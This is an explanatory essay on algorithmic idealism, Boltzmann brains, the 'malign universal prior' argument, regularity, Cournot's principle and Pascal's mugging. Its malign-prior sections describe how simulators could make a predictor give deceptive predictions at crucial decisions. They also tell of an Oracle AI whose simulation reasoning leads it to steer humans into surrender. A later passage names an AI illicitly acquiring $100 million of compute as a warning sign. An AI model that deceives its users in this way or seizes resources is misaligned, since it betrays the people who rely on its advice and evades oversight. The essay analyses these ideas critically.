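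The conclusion also undermines itself. People believe in such a universe because of physics they remember learning, and if they are probably Boltzmann brains, those memories are probably false. The physicist Sean Carroll calls this *cognitive instability*, as McQueen and Müller (2026) explain in *Realism about the external world*. This instability suggests a way to reject any cosmological model in which Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers, even one that fits every observation.

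But the argument needs a rule that physics does not supply. A cosmological model can provide an estimate of how many brains of each kind exist, and the rule turns that estimate into a probability. One such rule is the philosopher Adam Elga's principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every observer whose situation one cannot distinguish from one's own. Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, calls this principle a logically independent addition to our physical theories. The principle also gives no answer for an infinite series of copies, each slightly less like the original than the last.

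### Algorithmic idealism

Müller's alternative, algorithmic idealism, starts from experiences rather than a world. It has two postulates. The first is that a person at any moment is a *self state*, an abstract pattern made up of all the information in them, with no location in a universe. The second is that the next self state occurs at random, with the probability that a universal method of induction would assign it.

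In the simplest version, the *bit model*, a self state is a finite string of zeros and ones, and each step adds one bit. The chance of acquiring the bits y after x is P(y | x), where P is the normalised Solomonoff prior. This is the usual formula for prediction, but Müller interprets it as the objective chance of what will happen to someone, whatever they believe. For example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of falling, even if it cannot have beliefs about tables.

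On this view, Bob can't meaningfully ask whether he is really the person on the planet or one of the copies, because the pattern x occurs in all of them. McQueen and Müller compare this to asking whether the number five is really the fingers on your left hand or the fingers on your right. Bob can still ask whether his next bits will be more like z or y, and the formula for answering that question does not include the number of copies.

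A theory that doesn't assume an external world has to explain why people seem to live in one. Müller proves that if someone's bits follow the chances in the bit model, then for any computable probability distribution μ, there is a probability of at least 2^−K(μ) that those chances converge to the ones given by μ. If they do, the person's experiences look like those of someone living under the laws that μ describes. This minimum probability is higher for simpler laws.

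Sienicki's *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024, revised 2026) separates theorems like this one from the predictions about Boltzmann brains, which are persuasive only to people who accept the postulates. He also notes that the bit model does not allow forgetting, because its strings only grow. One odd result is that everyone always has a next experience. In an example of Müller's, a meteorite has a 99% chance of killing Bob from his friend Alice's perspective, but Bob will experience something else next. Müller suspects that Bob's survival with his memories intact is an artefact of a model without forgetting.

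### Why the copies add so little

The claim that disorder is improbable depends on which programs print x. Suppose Bob's record is a million bits long, and a 1,000-bit program can run the universe and follow a person on a planet. Many chance events shape a life, so this program gives Bob's exact record a probability of only 2^−100,000. Müller considers two ways a program could follow a fluctuation instead.

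| What the program follows | Length of code | Probability of Bob's record | Weight on Bob's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person on a planet | 1,000 bits | 2^−100,000 | 2^−101,000 |
| Any fluctuation with a growing record | 1,000 bits | 2^−1,000,000 | 2^−1,001,000 |
| A fluctuation that matches Bob | 101,050 bits | 1 | 2^−101,050 |

The program in the second row is short, but it almost never finds Bob. A universe with 10^90 copies of his brain has vastly more fluctuations that hold other million-bit records, and only one fluctuation in 2^1,000,000 matches his. A universe a thousand times larger would have a thousand times as many copies of Bob, but also a thousand times as many other fluctuations, so the chance of finding him would stay the same.

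The program in the third row always finds Bob because it searches specifically for his record, so it must contain a description of that record. The shortest description here takes 101,000 bits, which covers the planet program and the details of Bob's life. The instruction to search adds an assumed 50 bits, so the program has 2^−50 of the planet program's weight, or about one part in 10^15.

Müller concludes that Boltzmann brains are irrelevant to what anyone will experience, and that cosmologists cannot use them to rule out models. The third row supports a slightly weaker claim, because disorder gets some weight. The amount depends on the length of the extra instructions, which Müller does not calculate. A program can also produce disorder after x without Boltzmann brains, by describing Bob's record so far and then copying random input. Bob should give this a small probability for the same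 reason he should give one to any sudden change at an unremarkable moment, and the number 10^90 does not affect that probability.

This arithmetic doesn't require idealism. Someone who thinks Bob lives in a real universe could weight the copies by their locators, as UDASSA does, and get the same figures. The result depends on whether weight goes equally to every copy or to the programs that find them.

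### What is a self?

Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher, believes in an external physical world. He and Müller wrote their July 2026 paper as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. McQueen first objects that it is unclear what P(y | x) is a probability of. Moving from state x to state y seems to require a self that moves, and he argues that Müller has no good account of one.

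If selves are real things that jump from state to state, there is a definite number of them, and one can again ask how many are in each kind of state, a question Müller wanted to avoid. Some bodies would also have no self. McQueen asks who you would be talking to if a relative made an improbable jump into a disordered state while you went on seeing them behave normally. Similarly, if surgeons separated the two halves of a brain and each half lived on in its own body, the self would go to one body or the other, each with a chance of about one half, and nobody could tell which body had no self.

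Alternatively, a self might be only a convenient name for a series of connected states, as the philosopher Derek Parfit thought. But on McQueen's reading, Parfit's states are connected by being in bodies that persist through space and time, whereas Müller's states have no location. Similar thoughts don't connect Müller's states either, because the state of reading this sentence has several possible successors, such as reading the next one, rereading this one or throwing the page away. And if the most probable next state always counted as the same self, no self could ever have an improbable experience.

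Müller agrees that there is no fundamental self. He treats "What will happen to me next?" as a basic question that does not need a definition of "me". Suppose a machine duplicates Alice, then duplicates both copies, and so on for n rounds, until there are 2^n conscious people who remember being Alice. No fact an outsider could check determines which of them she became, but P still gives the chances she should have expected beforehand. He adds that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean.

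This comparison is limited because physicists can repeat a quantum experiment and publish the frequencies, but nobody can do the same for Alice, since all 2^n histories occur, including the least probable. Müller replies that a lottery winner does not refute probability theory. But outsiders can check a lottery by counting the losing tickets, whereas counting Alice's successors would support giving them equal chances, and P generally gives them unequal ones. In the joint paper, Müller concedes that the meaning of P(y | x) needs more work, partly because one cannot generally relate it to the results of a repeated experiment.

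### Could a Boltzmann brain sense the chaos around it?

McQueen's second objection is that x may contain more than the observer is aware of. The insect's nervous system may register the edge of the table even if the insect is unaware of it. Similarly, the outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might register the surrounding chaos while its conscious memories are of an ordinary life. Its disintegration would then be predictable from its self state, so P(y | x) might not be low. McQueen thinks leaving such signals out of x would be an ad hoc way to save the theory.

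Müller's reply relies on entropy, a measure of disorder. For any two parts A and B of a system,

S(AB) ≤ S(A) + S(B),

where S is the entropy. The two sides are equal only if the parts carry no information about each other. Most fluctuations that contain Bob's brain are as disordered as they can be while still containing it, so the brain and its surroundings are almost independent. Neither the conscious nor the unconscious part of x then helps to predict y, and the shortest way to describe y is to list its bits. On a planet, a brain and its surroundings share a history, which makes z much easier to compress.

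He accepts that P(y | x) would be high for a brain whose unconscious part did register the chaos, but says that the vast majority of Boltzmann brains are not like this. This defence is awkward because he also holds that numbers of brains are irrelevant. People know only the conscious part of their own state, so they need a probability for each complete state compatible with that part. Taking these probabilities from P would be more consistent, and P should give little weight to a state that combines an orderly life with an unexplained trace of chaos. McQueen and Müller agree that Müller's theory still needs an account of how people should form expectations when they know only part of their state.

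### Simulators who intervene

A fluctuation resembles Bob only by chance, so a program that searches for him among fluctuations has to contain his record. Simulators could produce Bob by running the laws of his universe, so a program for their world does not have to describe him.

Müller thinks the number of simulations is as irrelevant as the number of Boltzmann brains. If a computer runs a simple simulated world without outside input, the program for that world already had its weight in the prior, and running it changes nothing for the people inside. He compares running the program to watching a documentary about a war, which does not affect the soldiers in it. If the programmers start to communicate with the simulated people, the shortest program for those people's experiences must eventually include the programmers' world. The programmers' choices then affect what the simulated people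 can expect.

In Müller's later paper, someone watches a simulated being called Charlie, then suddenly adds a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit to the simulation, next to her house. The Charlie on the screen, whom Müller calls a *changeling*, is astonished. Müller claims the original Charlie will probably go on experiencing a world with no rabbit, because nothing in her state indicated one.

This assumes that the rabbit takes many extra bits to describe, which is true if the program covers only the simulated world. But a program for the outer world would produce both the simulated world and the rabbit, because the person who adds the rabbit is part of the outer world. If that program were short enough, P could favour the rabbit.

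### Is the universal prior malign?

Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign" because simulators could exploit it. *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) discusses the post, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail. Suppose a reasoner uses the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room, another simulates the Earth, and another simulates the universe from its beginning. The last may be the shortest, because the early universe is easier to describe than the Earth, and the prior does not penalize its long running time. Other programs simulate other universes, and in some of those someone might be simulating ours.

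Such a universe could be very simple. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, can be written in 6 bytes of code in some programming languages. Xu guesses that 8 more bytes could specify a starting pattern from which intelligent life evolves, and 2 more could specify a rule for reading one cell at regular intervals. He thinks the total is probably between 10 and 1,000 bytes.

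The inhabitants of this universe could work out that the cell's history contributes to the Solomonoff prior. They could then simulate other universes until they found someone about to use the prior for an important decision. They could make the cell print that person's observations so far, followed by whatever prediction would lead to the decision the inhabitants want.

Xu answers the objection that a program that starts out honest and then deceives must be longer than one that is always honest by arguing that the simulators' program doesn't have to specify when the deception starts, because its inhabitants choose the moment. The program "the sun rises every day until a named date and never again", by contrast, needs extra bits to specify its date.

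The simulators also need to predict well only in some cases. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that gives the simulators' program a large weight, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on important decisions in those universes, the simulators could raise their weight there by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12. This would gain them 30 to 40 bits against ordinary programs, which have to specify one observer among everything in the universe.

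One objection is that different simulators would want different things, so their efforts would cancel out. Xu replies that weight falls so steeply with program length that a single simple universe could dominate any given decision. A second objection is that the simplest cells to describe are those at the start of the universe, before anyone exists to control them. Christiano answers that ordinary programs have a similar problem, because they must start reading at some late and complicated moment.

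Solomonoff's bound limits the number of large prediction errors but not when they occur. It therefore does not exclude this kind of deception, because simulators could cause the errors only at the few decisions that matter most.

Someone who predicts with the prior would expect the simulators' output in proportion to its weight. The simulators' program has printed every observation so far and will go on printing, so neither conflicting evidence nor an end to the output removes that weight. The argument therefore depends on whether the simulators' programs are short enough to compete. If they are, then under algorithmic idealism the simulators would control people's experiences as well as their predictions, because Müller treats these probabilities as the actual chances of what people will experience.

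### An argument without Solomonoff's prior

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, tells a story about a superintelligent predictor called the Oracle. Humans are in a territorial dispute with aliens and can either go to war or give in. For each option, they ask the Oracle how likely it is that their president will approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis. By any normal calculation the humans would win a war, and the aliens' demands are unjust.

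But simulating only an Oracle and its observations takes little compute. For every real Oracle at a moment like this, there could be millions of simulated ones. The Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulators probably have values closer to the aliens'. The simulators would want real Oracles to recommend giving in, so they would show a simulated Oracle an approving president if it recommended this and a disapproving one if it did not. The Oracle therefore predicts that recommending this will win approval, and the humans surrender their territory.

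This version of the argument assumes that every copy of the Oracle is equally likely, without reference to program length. The Boltzmann brain argument has the same premise. Matolcsi acknowledges that counts of copies are undefined in an infinite universe, so one needs a measure over moments of experience. The Solomonoff prior can provide one, although he finds it "very wacky" to give a moment more weight because it is easier to describe. The argument therefore needs some rule that gives simulated moments most of the weight, though that rule need not be the Solomonoff prior. Matolcsi expects any satisfactory rule to give Boltzmann brains very little weight.

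Simulators may be especially interested in how people think about simulations, so he thinks there is a good chance that he is in a short simulation while he writes about them. He even thinks there is a "decent chance" that he will see a message of thanks in the sky when he finishes. But he would refuse a $100 bet that the message will appear, because money is worth little in a simulation that is about to end.

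Suppose there is a 90% chance that he is in a simulation where the message appears, and a 10% chance that he is in the real world, where it does not. If a dollar in the simulation is worth a thousandth of a real one, an even $100 bet that the message will appear has an expected gain of 9 cents and an expected loss of $10. In Matolcsi's view, the humans made a similar mistake when they asked the Oracle only for a probability. A decision about war matters far more in the real world than in a simulation that contains only an Oracle.

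This explains why someone might act as if there will be no message, but not why they should be surprised to see one. One reader of the post likewise said that thinking in terms of expected value did not explain why he would not expect to see such things. If the 90% is right, people should expect the message in the ordinary sense of the word, however they bet. The reason to doubt the 90% has to come from the rule that gives simulated moments so much weight.

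### Reasoners inside the universe

Cole Wyeth used to reject the malign-prior argument. He thought that if a correct method of reasoning gave simulators a high probability, people should believe in the simulators rather than call this an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he says that conversations at a conference, especially with Sam Eisenstat, partly changed his mind.

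The universal prior covers strings of observations from anywhere in a universe, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. An ordinary program therefore needs extra bits to specify that its observations come from a reasoner. The simulators care only about those who make decisions, so their program needs few of these bits. But people who use the prior already know that they are reasoners and that any calculation they do takes place inside the universe. If Wyeth is right, part of the simulators' weight comes from ignoring this knowledge, and people should not count that part when deciding what to expect.

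According to a review posted under Xu's article, the same weakness extends to any reasoner that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and is intelligent enough to work out what simulators would want.

Wyeth also quotes an argument by Wei Dai in which a civilisation builds a trillion full-scale reconstructions of a planet, with hidden machines that can intervene at crucial moments. If each reconstruction takes about as many bits to locate as the original planet, the reconstructions together have a trillion times its weight. This is the same conclusion the presumptuous philosopher reaches, and it depends on the same premise, that having more copies does not make each one harder to locate.

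The people on the original planet will see no interventions, which should count against the idea that they live in a reconstruction. Dai answers that the simulators can end each reconstruction after they intervene and start a new one that matches the original planet's latest history. Wyeth replies that the crucial moments are simple to describe, and the number of simple descriptions is limited, so these moments must eventually become rare. The people should therefore learn that nobody will intervene, though this could take many years.

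The simulators' universe must also be simple, and intelligent life must evolve in it fairly early, because a very late time may take many bits to specify. The simulators need enormous computing power and a strong desire to influence other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rival simulators whose behaviour they can't calculate. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that the prior is not malign in practice.

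### One user or many

Charlie Steiner, one of the writers listed in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, initially thought the prior was not particularly malign. He tried to confirm this by estimating the lengths of the competing programs, and found that the result depends on how many people use the prior.

Suppose there are a billion similar people in the universe. An ordinary program needs about 30 bits to specify one of them. If only one of them uses the prior, the simulators can specify that person as "the one who uses the prior", which saves the 30 bits and gives their program a billion times the weight of the ordinary one. If a million people use it, the simulators need 20 bits to choose among them and save only 10. If everyone uses it, they save nothing, but they could still easily specify someone who stands out, such as the first person to use the prior for a crucial decision.

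Steiner concluded that the prior is malign but that this hardly matters. Nobody can calculate the prior exactly, so simulators have no users to influence. A practical approximation could not run the simulators' universe long enough to produce their message. Working out the message by reasoning would also be very hard, because the inhabitants of a simple universe can have complicated aims, as humans do.

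His answer addresses the practical worry, but not the universal prior as an ideal of rational belief. Wyeth's diagnosis is more useful there. If the simulators gain their advantage because the prior leaves out the reasoner's place in the universe, a prior that included it would give them less weight.

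## What a small prior probability says about a scenario

Under the universal prior, a reasoner gives some weight to being a Boltzmann brain or the target of distant simulators. Some people conclude from such small weights that the scenario must stay under consideration because its probability is not zero, while others conclude that anything so improbable will not happen. Philosophers and mathematicians have turned these conclusions into general rules, called regularity and Cournot's principle respectively.

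### Keeping every possibility above zero

*Regularity* is the rule that only impossible events should have a probability of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley named a version of it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they were mistaken. Lindley advised leaving a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change one's mind.

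The philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms also favoured regularity, and Skyrms regarded certainty about anything that could be false as dogmatism. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, which goes on to criticise the rule, describes another argument for it, from Abner Shimony and John Kemeny. Someone who gives an event a probability of zero should be willing to accept a bet that costs them $100 if the event happens and pays nothing otherwise, which seems foolish if the event is possible.

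Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes that sensible universal priors seem to obey Cromwell's rule. Solomonoff's prior gives every finite record some probability, but no prior can do this for every endless one. At most ten endless sequences of heads and tails can have a probability of a tenth or more, at most a thousand can have a thousandth or more, and so on. One could therefore put all the sequences with a positive probability in a numbered list. Cantor proved that no numbered list can include every endless sequence, so most of them must get zero. Solomonoff's prior gives a positive probability to the sequences that a program can print and zero to the rest.

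Lewis and Skyrms hoped to avoid this with *infinitesimals*, positive numbers smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every other such fraction. Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals do not help. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second for ever, and let p be the probability that every toss lands heads. The first toss has to land heads, which has a probability of 1/2, and then all the later tosses have to land heads too. But the later tosses are also an endless series of fair tosses that merely starts a second later, so the probability that they all land heads should be p as well. This gives

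p = ½ × p,

and the only solution is p = 0. Half of a positive infinitesimal is a smaller infinitesimal, so no infinitesimal fits the equation.

Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, disputes the step that gives both events the same probability. "All heads from the second toss" can happen whether the first toss lands heads or tails, whereas "all heads from the first toss" also requires heads on the first toss. A defender of regularity can therefore say that "all heads from the second toss" is twice as probable. *A Better Way of Framing Williamson's Coin-Tossing Argument* (2022) restates the argument in terms of shifting the whole sequence by one toss, and concludes that it still fails.

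*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* gives an example that avoids these objections. A dartboard has an endless sequence of lines from its centre to its edge, each one radian (about 57 degrees) further round than the last. No two lines coincide, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Rotating the pattern by one radian moves each line to the position of the next, so the new pattern is the old one without its first line. Under regularity, a dart must be more likely to land on the old pattern than on the new one, although they differ only by a rotation. A defender of regularity might accept this because the old pattern contains the new one, but the paper also constructs pairs of patterns that do not overlap. *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2022) proves more generally that no probability assignment can be regular if there are enough possibilities, even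 if it uses infinitesimals.

All these arguments concern endless sequences or infinitely precise positions, which nobody observes. Giving a positive probability to anything a person could record in a finite time has little downside and lets a reasoner learn from evidence. But a reasoner can satisfy regularity by giving a scenario a probability of either 40% or 10^−100, so regularity doesn't determine how strongly to expect it.

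### Events too improbable to expect

Jacob Bernoulli argued in *The Art of Conjecturing* (1713) that people have to treat some events as certain when they are only extremely probable. He wanted magistrates to settle whether this required 99 chances in 100 or 999 in 1,000, according to *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (Gurevich and Passmore, 2011). In 1843, the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot went further, arguing that we can learn about the world from probability theory only by ruling out events with a vanishingly small probability, such as a heavy cone balancing on its tip. *Cournot's principle* is the rule that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (Bruno, 2024) describes it as one of the oldest answers to how the mathematics relates to experiments.

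Cournot's principle connects a measure to an expectation. A measure only assigns sizes to sets of possibilities. If all sequences of 10,000 coin tosses have the same measure, those with between 47% and 53% heads make up all but about two billionths of the total. This is a fact about counting, and it implies nothing about a real coin until we add Cournot's principle, which says that the actual sequence will not be in the tiny remaining set. One should therefore expect between 47% and 53% heads. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) credits the mathematician Paul Lévy with the clearest statement in the 1920s that this principle is probability's only connection to reality.

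People can also use the principle in reverse, as a test. If someone names an event that would be very improbable with a fair coin, and it then happens, they should doubt that the coin is fair.

In 1939 Émile Borel proposed ignoring probabilities of 10^−6 on the human scale, 10^−15 on the scale of the Earth and 10^−50 on the scale of the cosmos. The limits need to differ because a one-in-a-million event has many more chances to happen on a planet with billions of people than in one person's life.

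The principle has always had critics. Emanuel Czuber, who wrote an influential German textbook, objected that an event can happen however small its probability. The philosopher Johannes von Kries thought the mathematics showed only that a very lopsided result is as unlikely as some long run of heads. Shafer and Vovk point out that this can look like a quibble over words, since von Kries would also have acted as if neither would happen. More recently, Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms called the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy". Shafer (2024) quotes this remark in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* before defending a modified version of the principle.

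Bruno de Finetti mocked the principle, but he agreed that people should act as if very improbable events will not happen, because that is part of what it means to consider them very improbable. This seems right for someone who already treats the weights as degrees of belief, and they need no further principle. The principle matters more to someone who starts with a measure and has not yet decided what it represents.

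### Twenty coin flips

Any particular sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has a prior probability of one in 1,048,576, yet every run of twenty tosses produces one such sequence. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, uses this example to show how easily a person can come to believe something with a tiny prior, in this case just by watching the tosses.

Now suppose a friend seals a prediction in an envelope before the tosses, and the results match it. The match is a good reason to suspect a trick, even though this sequence is no less probable than any other. Say there was one chance in 10,000 that the friend could control the coin or swap the envelope. A trick would make a match certain, whereas luck would produce one once in 1,048,576 tries, so the odds are now about 105 to 1 in favour of a trick.

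Without the envelope, the same twenty results are no evidence of a trick. The friend might have been controlling the coin, but we don't know which sequence the friend wanted. If all 1,048,576 sequences are equally plausible targets, the actual sequence is as probable under a trick as under luck, so the odds of a trick don't change.

Naming an event in advance also means less if people name many events. If 1,048,576 people each write down a sequence of twenty heads and tails and then toss a coin twenty times, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them matches their own sequence.

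The event can be chosen afterwards, as long as the choice does not depend on the result. In one of Gurevich and Passmore's examples, a man draws the king of spades from a deck. Nobody is surprised unless he announced the card beforehand. But it would be just as surprising if a second person, who had no information about the draw, named the card after it was drawn.

A short description can serve the same purpose. Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey, drew lots for decades to decide which party got the top line on the ballot. The Democrats won 40 of the 41 draws. If the draws were fair, the chance of the Democrats winning at least 40 was about 1 in 52 billion. Nobody seems to have named this result in advance, but "the clerk's own party nearly always wins" is an obvious thing to look for. In 1985 the state's supreme court suggested changing the procedure but did not order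 a change.

There are few short descriptions, so a fair coin is unlikely to produce a record that has one. For 41 tosses, the chance of a record with a description of 20 bits or less is below one in a million. Gurevich and Passmore warn that the choice of language matters. The English phrase "all tosses but the last one came up heads" has 41 characters, so it is no shorter than a list of the 41 results. They propose measuring descriptions in terms relevant to the case.

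A user of the universal prior reaches the same suspicion by updating. Suppose a 20-bit program prints forty heads and a tail, and the copying program, which amounts to a fair coin, has a three-bit code. The 20-bit program gives that record a weight of 2^−20, and the copying program gives it 2^−44. Once the record appears, the 20-bit program is about 17 million times as probable as the copying program.

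Shafer's modern version of Cournot's principle uses bets. An event has a probability of 95% if some way of betting turns $1 into $20 whenever the event fails to happen, without risking more than the dollar. Only events for which a *simple* betting strategy does this count as predictions. In a lottery with a million tickets, one can test the prediction that ticket 7 will lose by betting a dollar that it will win, which pays a million dollars if it does. Betting a dollar on every ticket guarantees a million-dollar payout but costs a million dollars, so the bettor has shown nothing. In an article for *ERCIM News*, Shafer stresses that the bettor must choose the bets before seeing the outcome.

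### A scenario at odds of 10^−100

Suppose someone assigns a scenario a prior probability of 10^−100, then meets evidence ten billion times more probable if the scenario is true than if it is false. By Bayes's rule, the posterior is only 10^−90. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a mistake to stop there, because a reasoner with well-calibrated probabilities should almost never meet such strong evidence for such an improbable scenario.

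The scenario has a 10^−100 chance of being true. If it is false, the chance of seeing evidence that favours it by ten billion to one is at most one in ten billion. A person who tested one such scenario every day would expect to see evidence this strong about once in ten billion days. Someone who seems to have found it is much more likely to have misjudged the prior or overestimated the strength of the evidence.

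A prior of 10^−100 corresponds to a program of about 332 bits, and such estimates are easy to get wrong because there might be a much shorter description than the shortest one a person has thought of. If there is one chance in a thousand that the right figure is one in a million, the prior is about one in a billion overall, and the evidence raises the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of the scenario. But if there was also a one-in-a-million chance of a hoax that would look exactly the same, the evidence can favour the scenario by at most a million to one, which leaves its probability at about one in a thousand.

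*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies similar reasoning to calculations of the risk of global catastrophes. An expert's figure is the probability of the catastrophe *if the expert's argument is sound*. Suppose the figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk would be one in 10,000 if it did. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in ten million to the risk, a hundred times the expert's figure.

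People cannot make this allowance for error in advance for every scenario, because the probabilities of incompatible scenarios must not add up to more than one. Yudkowsky therefore revises his prior only after he has met strong evidence, not when someone asks him to imagine it. He admits that this is logically incoherent by Bayesian standards, but thinks it acceptable for a reasoner with limited computing power, who cannot work out all the consequences of their beliefs beforehand. His example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and makes an enormous promise in return.

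None of this applies to a record of 332 coin tosses. The recorded sequence also had a prior probability of about 10^−100, and there is excellent evidence that it occurred, but nobody wrote it down before the tosses.

### Russell's teapot

Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun between the Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody can prove it is not there. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi asks why people still expect space probes not to find it. The question "how likely is the teapot?" has the same four possible meanings as it did for the coins. The event here is that the next probe finds the teapot, and the figures are invented.

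| Question | Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| How much weight did the teapot have at the start? | Prior weight, before any observation | 10^−30 |
| How much does it have now? | Posterior | 10^−9 |
| If it is there, how likely is the next probe to find it? | Likelihood | 10^−6 |
| How far should we expect the next probe to find it? | Predictive probability | 10^−15 |

The teapot scenario has more weight now than it started with because people have learned that their planet has both teapot makers and rockets. In 2018 SpaceX launched a car into orbit around the Sun, so a teapot there is less absurd than it was when Russell wrote about it in 1952. Matolcsi doubts the teapot because complicated objects should not appear without a cause, and the teapot would still need one.

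"You can't disprove it" refers to the second row and means only that the figure is not zero. "A probe would almost certainly miss it" refers to the third row and explains why searches are poor evidence either way. After a million unsuccessful probes, the teapot would still have about 37% of the weight it had before the first. People who disbelieve in the teapot therefore rely almost entirely on their prior and on what they know about potters and rockets.

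The last row gives the anticipated measure of finding the teapot, not of seeing a picture of one. If the chance that a prankster will slip a teapot into the probe's photographs is one in a billion, a picture of a teapot is a million times more likely to be a prank than a discovery.

A probe might well photograph a pebble instead of the teapot. Nobody had asked about the pebble's exact shape, but that shape could have had a far lower prior than the teapot.

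### Do unprecedented events have a probability?

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that some scenarios have no single right figure for the second row. It calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value from the available evidence. The risk of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, even though no one has seen such an impact, because astronomers can track asteroids and every framework has to fit their measurements. The essay's main example of a non-canonical probability is the chance that AI will kill everyone.

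The argument assumes a reasoner with unlimited computing power and a perfect universal prior, but does not specify the universal machine. Suppose a catastrophe has a 90% chance under one group of theories and a 1% chance under another. On one machine, the high-risk theories have codes ten bits shorter than the low-risk ones, and on another, ten bits longer. If both groups predict everything observed so far equally well, the evidence cannot change the ratio of their weights. A reasoner using the first machine then assigns the catastrophe a probability of about 90%, while one using the second assigns it about 1%.

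The essay does not conclude that any figure is as good as any other. By the invariance theorem, the disagreement cannot exceed the number of bits needed to translate between the two machines. If the swing were two bits instead of twenty, the probabilities would be about 60% and 31%.

New evidence might not bring the two reasoners together either. Suppose an AI model discovers many previously unknown security flaws. Someone who fears losing control of AI may see this as a sign that the risk is growing, while someone who trusts institutions may see it as a warning that will lead governments to act in time. Both could update correctly within their own frameworks and end up further apart.

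The essay also raises a problem with defining the event. Some people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite history can settle whether a loss is permanent, because a recovery might always come later. Any program that sorts simulated futures into catastrophes and non-catastrophes has to stop reading each one at some point, so it will misclassify some. This difficulty comes from the word "permanent", so it does not affect a question such as whether anyone will be alive in 2100.

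One reader replied by imagining a planet that has never had a meteor impact. If its inhabitants saw an object the size of the Moon heading straight for them, they would not call the risk unknowable, because they could work it out from physics and geology. The reader argued that, similarly, everyday facts about algorithms, economics and politics provide more than enough evidence to outweigh an ideal reasoner's prior about AI, and that people who disagree about the risk already test each other's models against such facts. The essay's author answered that the inhabitants agree about how impacts work, whereas people disagree about which mechanism applies to AI, and more data helps only if the rival theories predict different data.

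The author is right about theories that agree on every observation so far, and such theories are easy to construct, such as one in which the sun stops rising on a named date. But it is a strong assumption that the serious rivals agree this completely. Each safe year counts against a theory with a constant yearly risk of catastrophe, just as each sunrise counts against a theory with a constant risk of the sun failing to rise. Evidence reverses a ten-bit advantage once it favours the other side by more than ten bits in total, and those bits can come from many small differences in what the theories predict about training, markets or governments. The reader's claim that present evidence is already enough is also unproven, since nobody can carry out the ideal calculation.

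The essay's own remedy is for the two sides to agree in advance on an observable event that must happen before the catastrophe, and on which way it should move both their estimates. For a new pandemic, the event could be sustained transmission between people. For AI, the essay suggests a system acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources illicitly and on its own.

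## Tiny probabilities attached to enormous stakes

A scenario can be too improbable to expect and still affect what someone should do. Few homeowners expect a fire this year, but many buy insurance because a fire would cost them so much. Decision theorists combine probability and stakes in *expected utility*, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. To calculate an action's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that action, then adds the results. A hypothesis that makes no noticeable difference to any prediction can therefore change which action is best, if the stakes are large enough.

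### Why predictions converge and utilities may not

A hypothesis with a weight of one in a million can add at most one in a million to the predicted probability of the next observation, because it can't give that observation a probability above 1. The weights of all the hypotheses add up to at most 1, so in any list of the hypotheses, those beyond some point have a negligible combined weight. A forecaster can leave them out and lose almost no accuracy.

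As Yudkowsky points out in *Pascal's Muggle*, nothing similar limits utilities. Suppose utility is the number of lives saved, and the nth hypothesis in a list has weight 2^−n. The table shows how much some of these hypotheses add to the expected number of lives saved if the stakes grow slowly, quickly or very quickly with n.

| Hypothesis | Weight (the most it can add to a prediction) | Adds if n lives are at stake | Adds if 2^n lives are at stake | Adds if 2^(2^n) lives are at stake |
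|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.375 | 1 | 32 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.16 | 1 | 134 million |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.01 | 1 | About 10^305 |
| Whole endless list | 1 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

If the nth hypothesis has probability 2^-n and puts n lives at stake, later hypotheses soon add almost nothing to the expected total, just as they soon stop affecting predictions. With 2^n lives at stake, every hypothesis adds exactly one expected life, however improbable it is. With 2^(2^n), each hypothesis adds more than all the earlier ones combined. Under a universal prior the stakes can grow even faster, because a short program can describe a vast number of lives.

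### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story he called *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God. A stranger demands five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside the simulated world you live in to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

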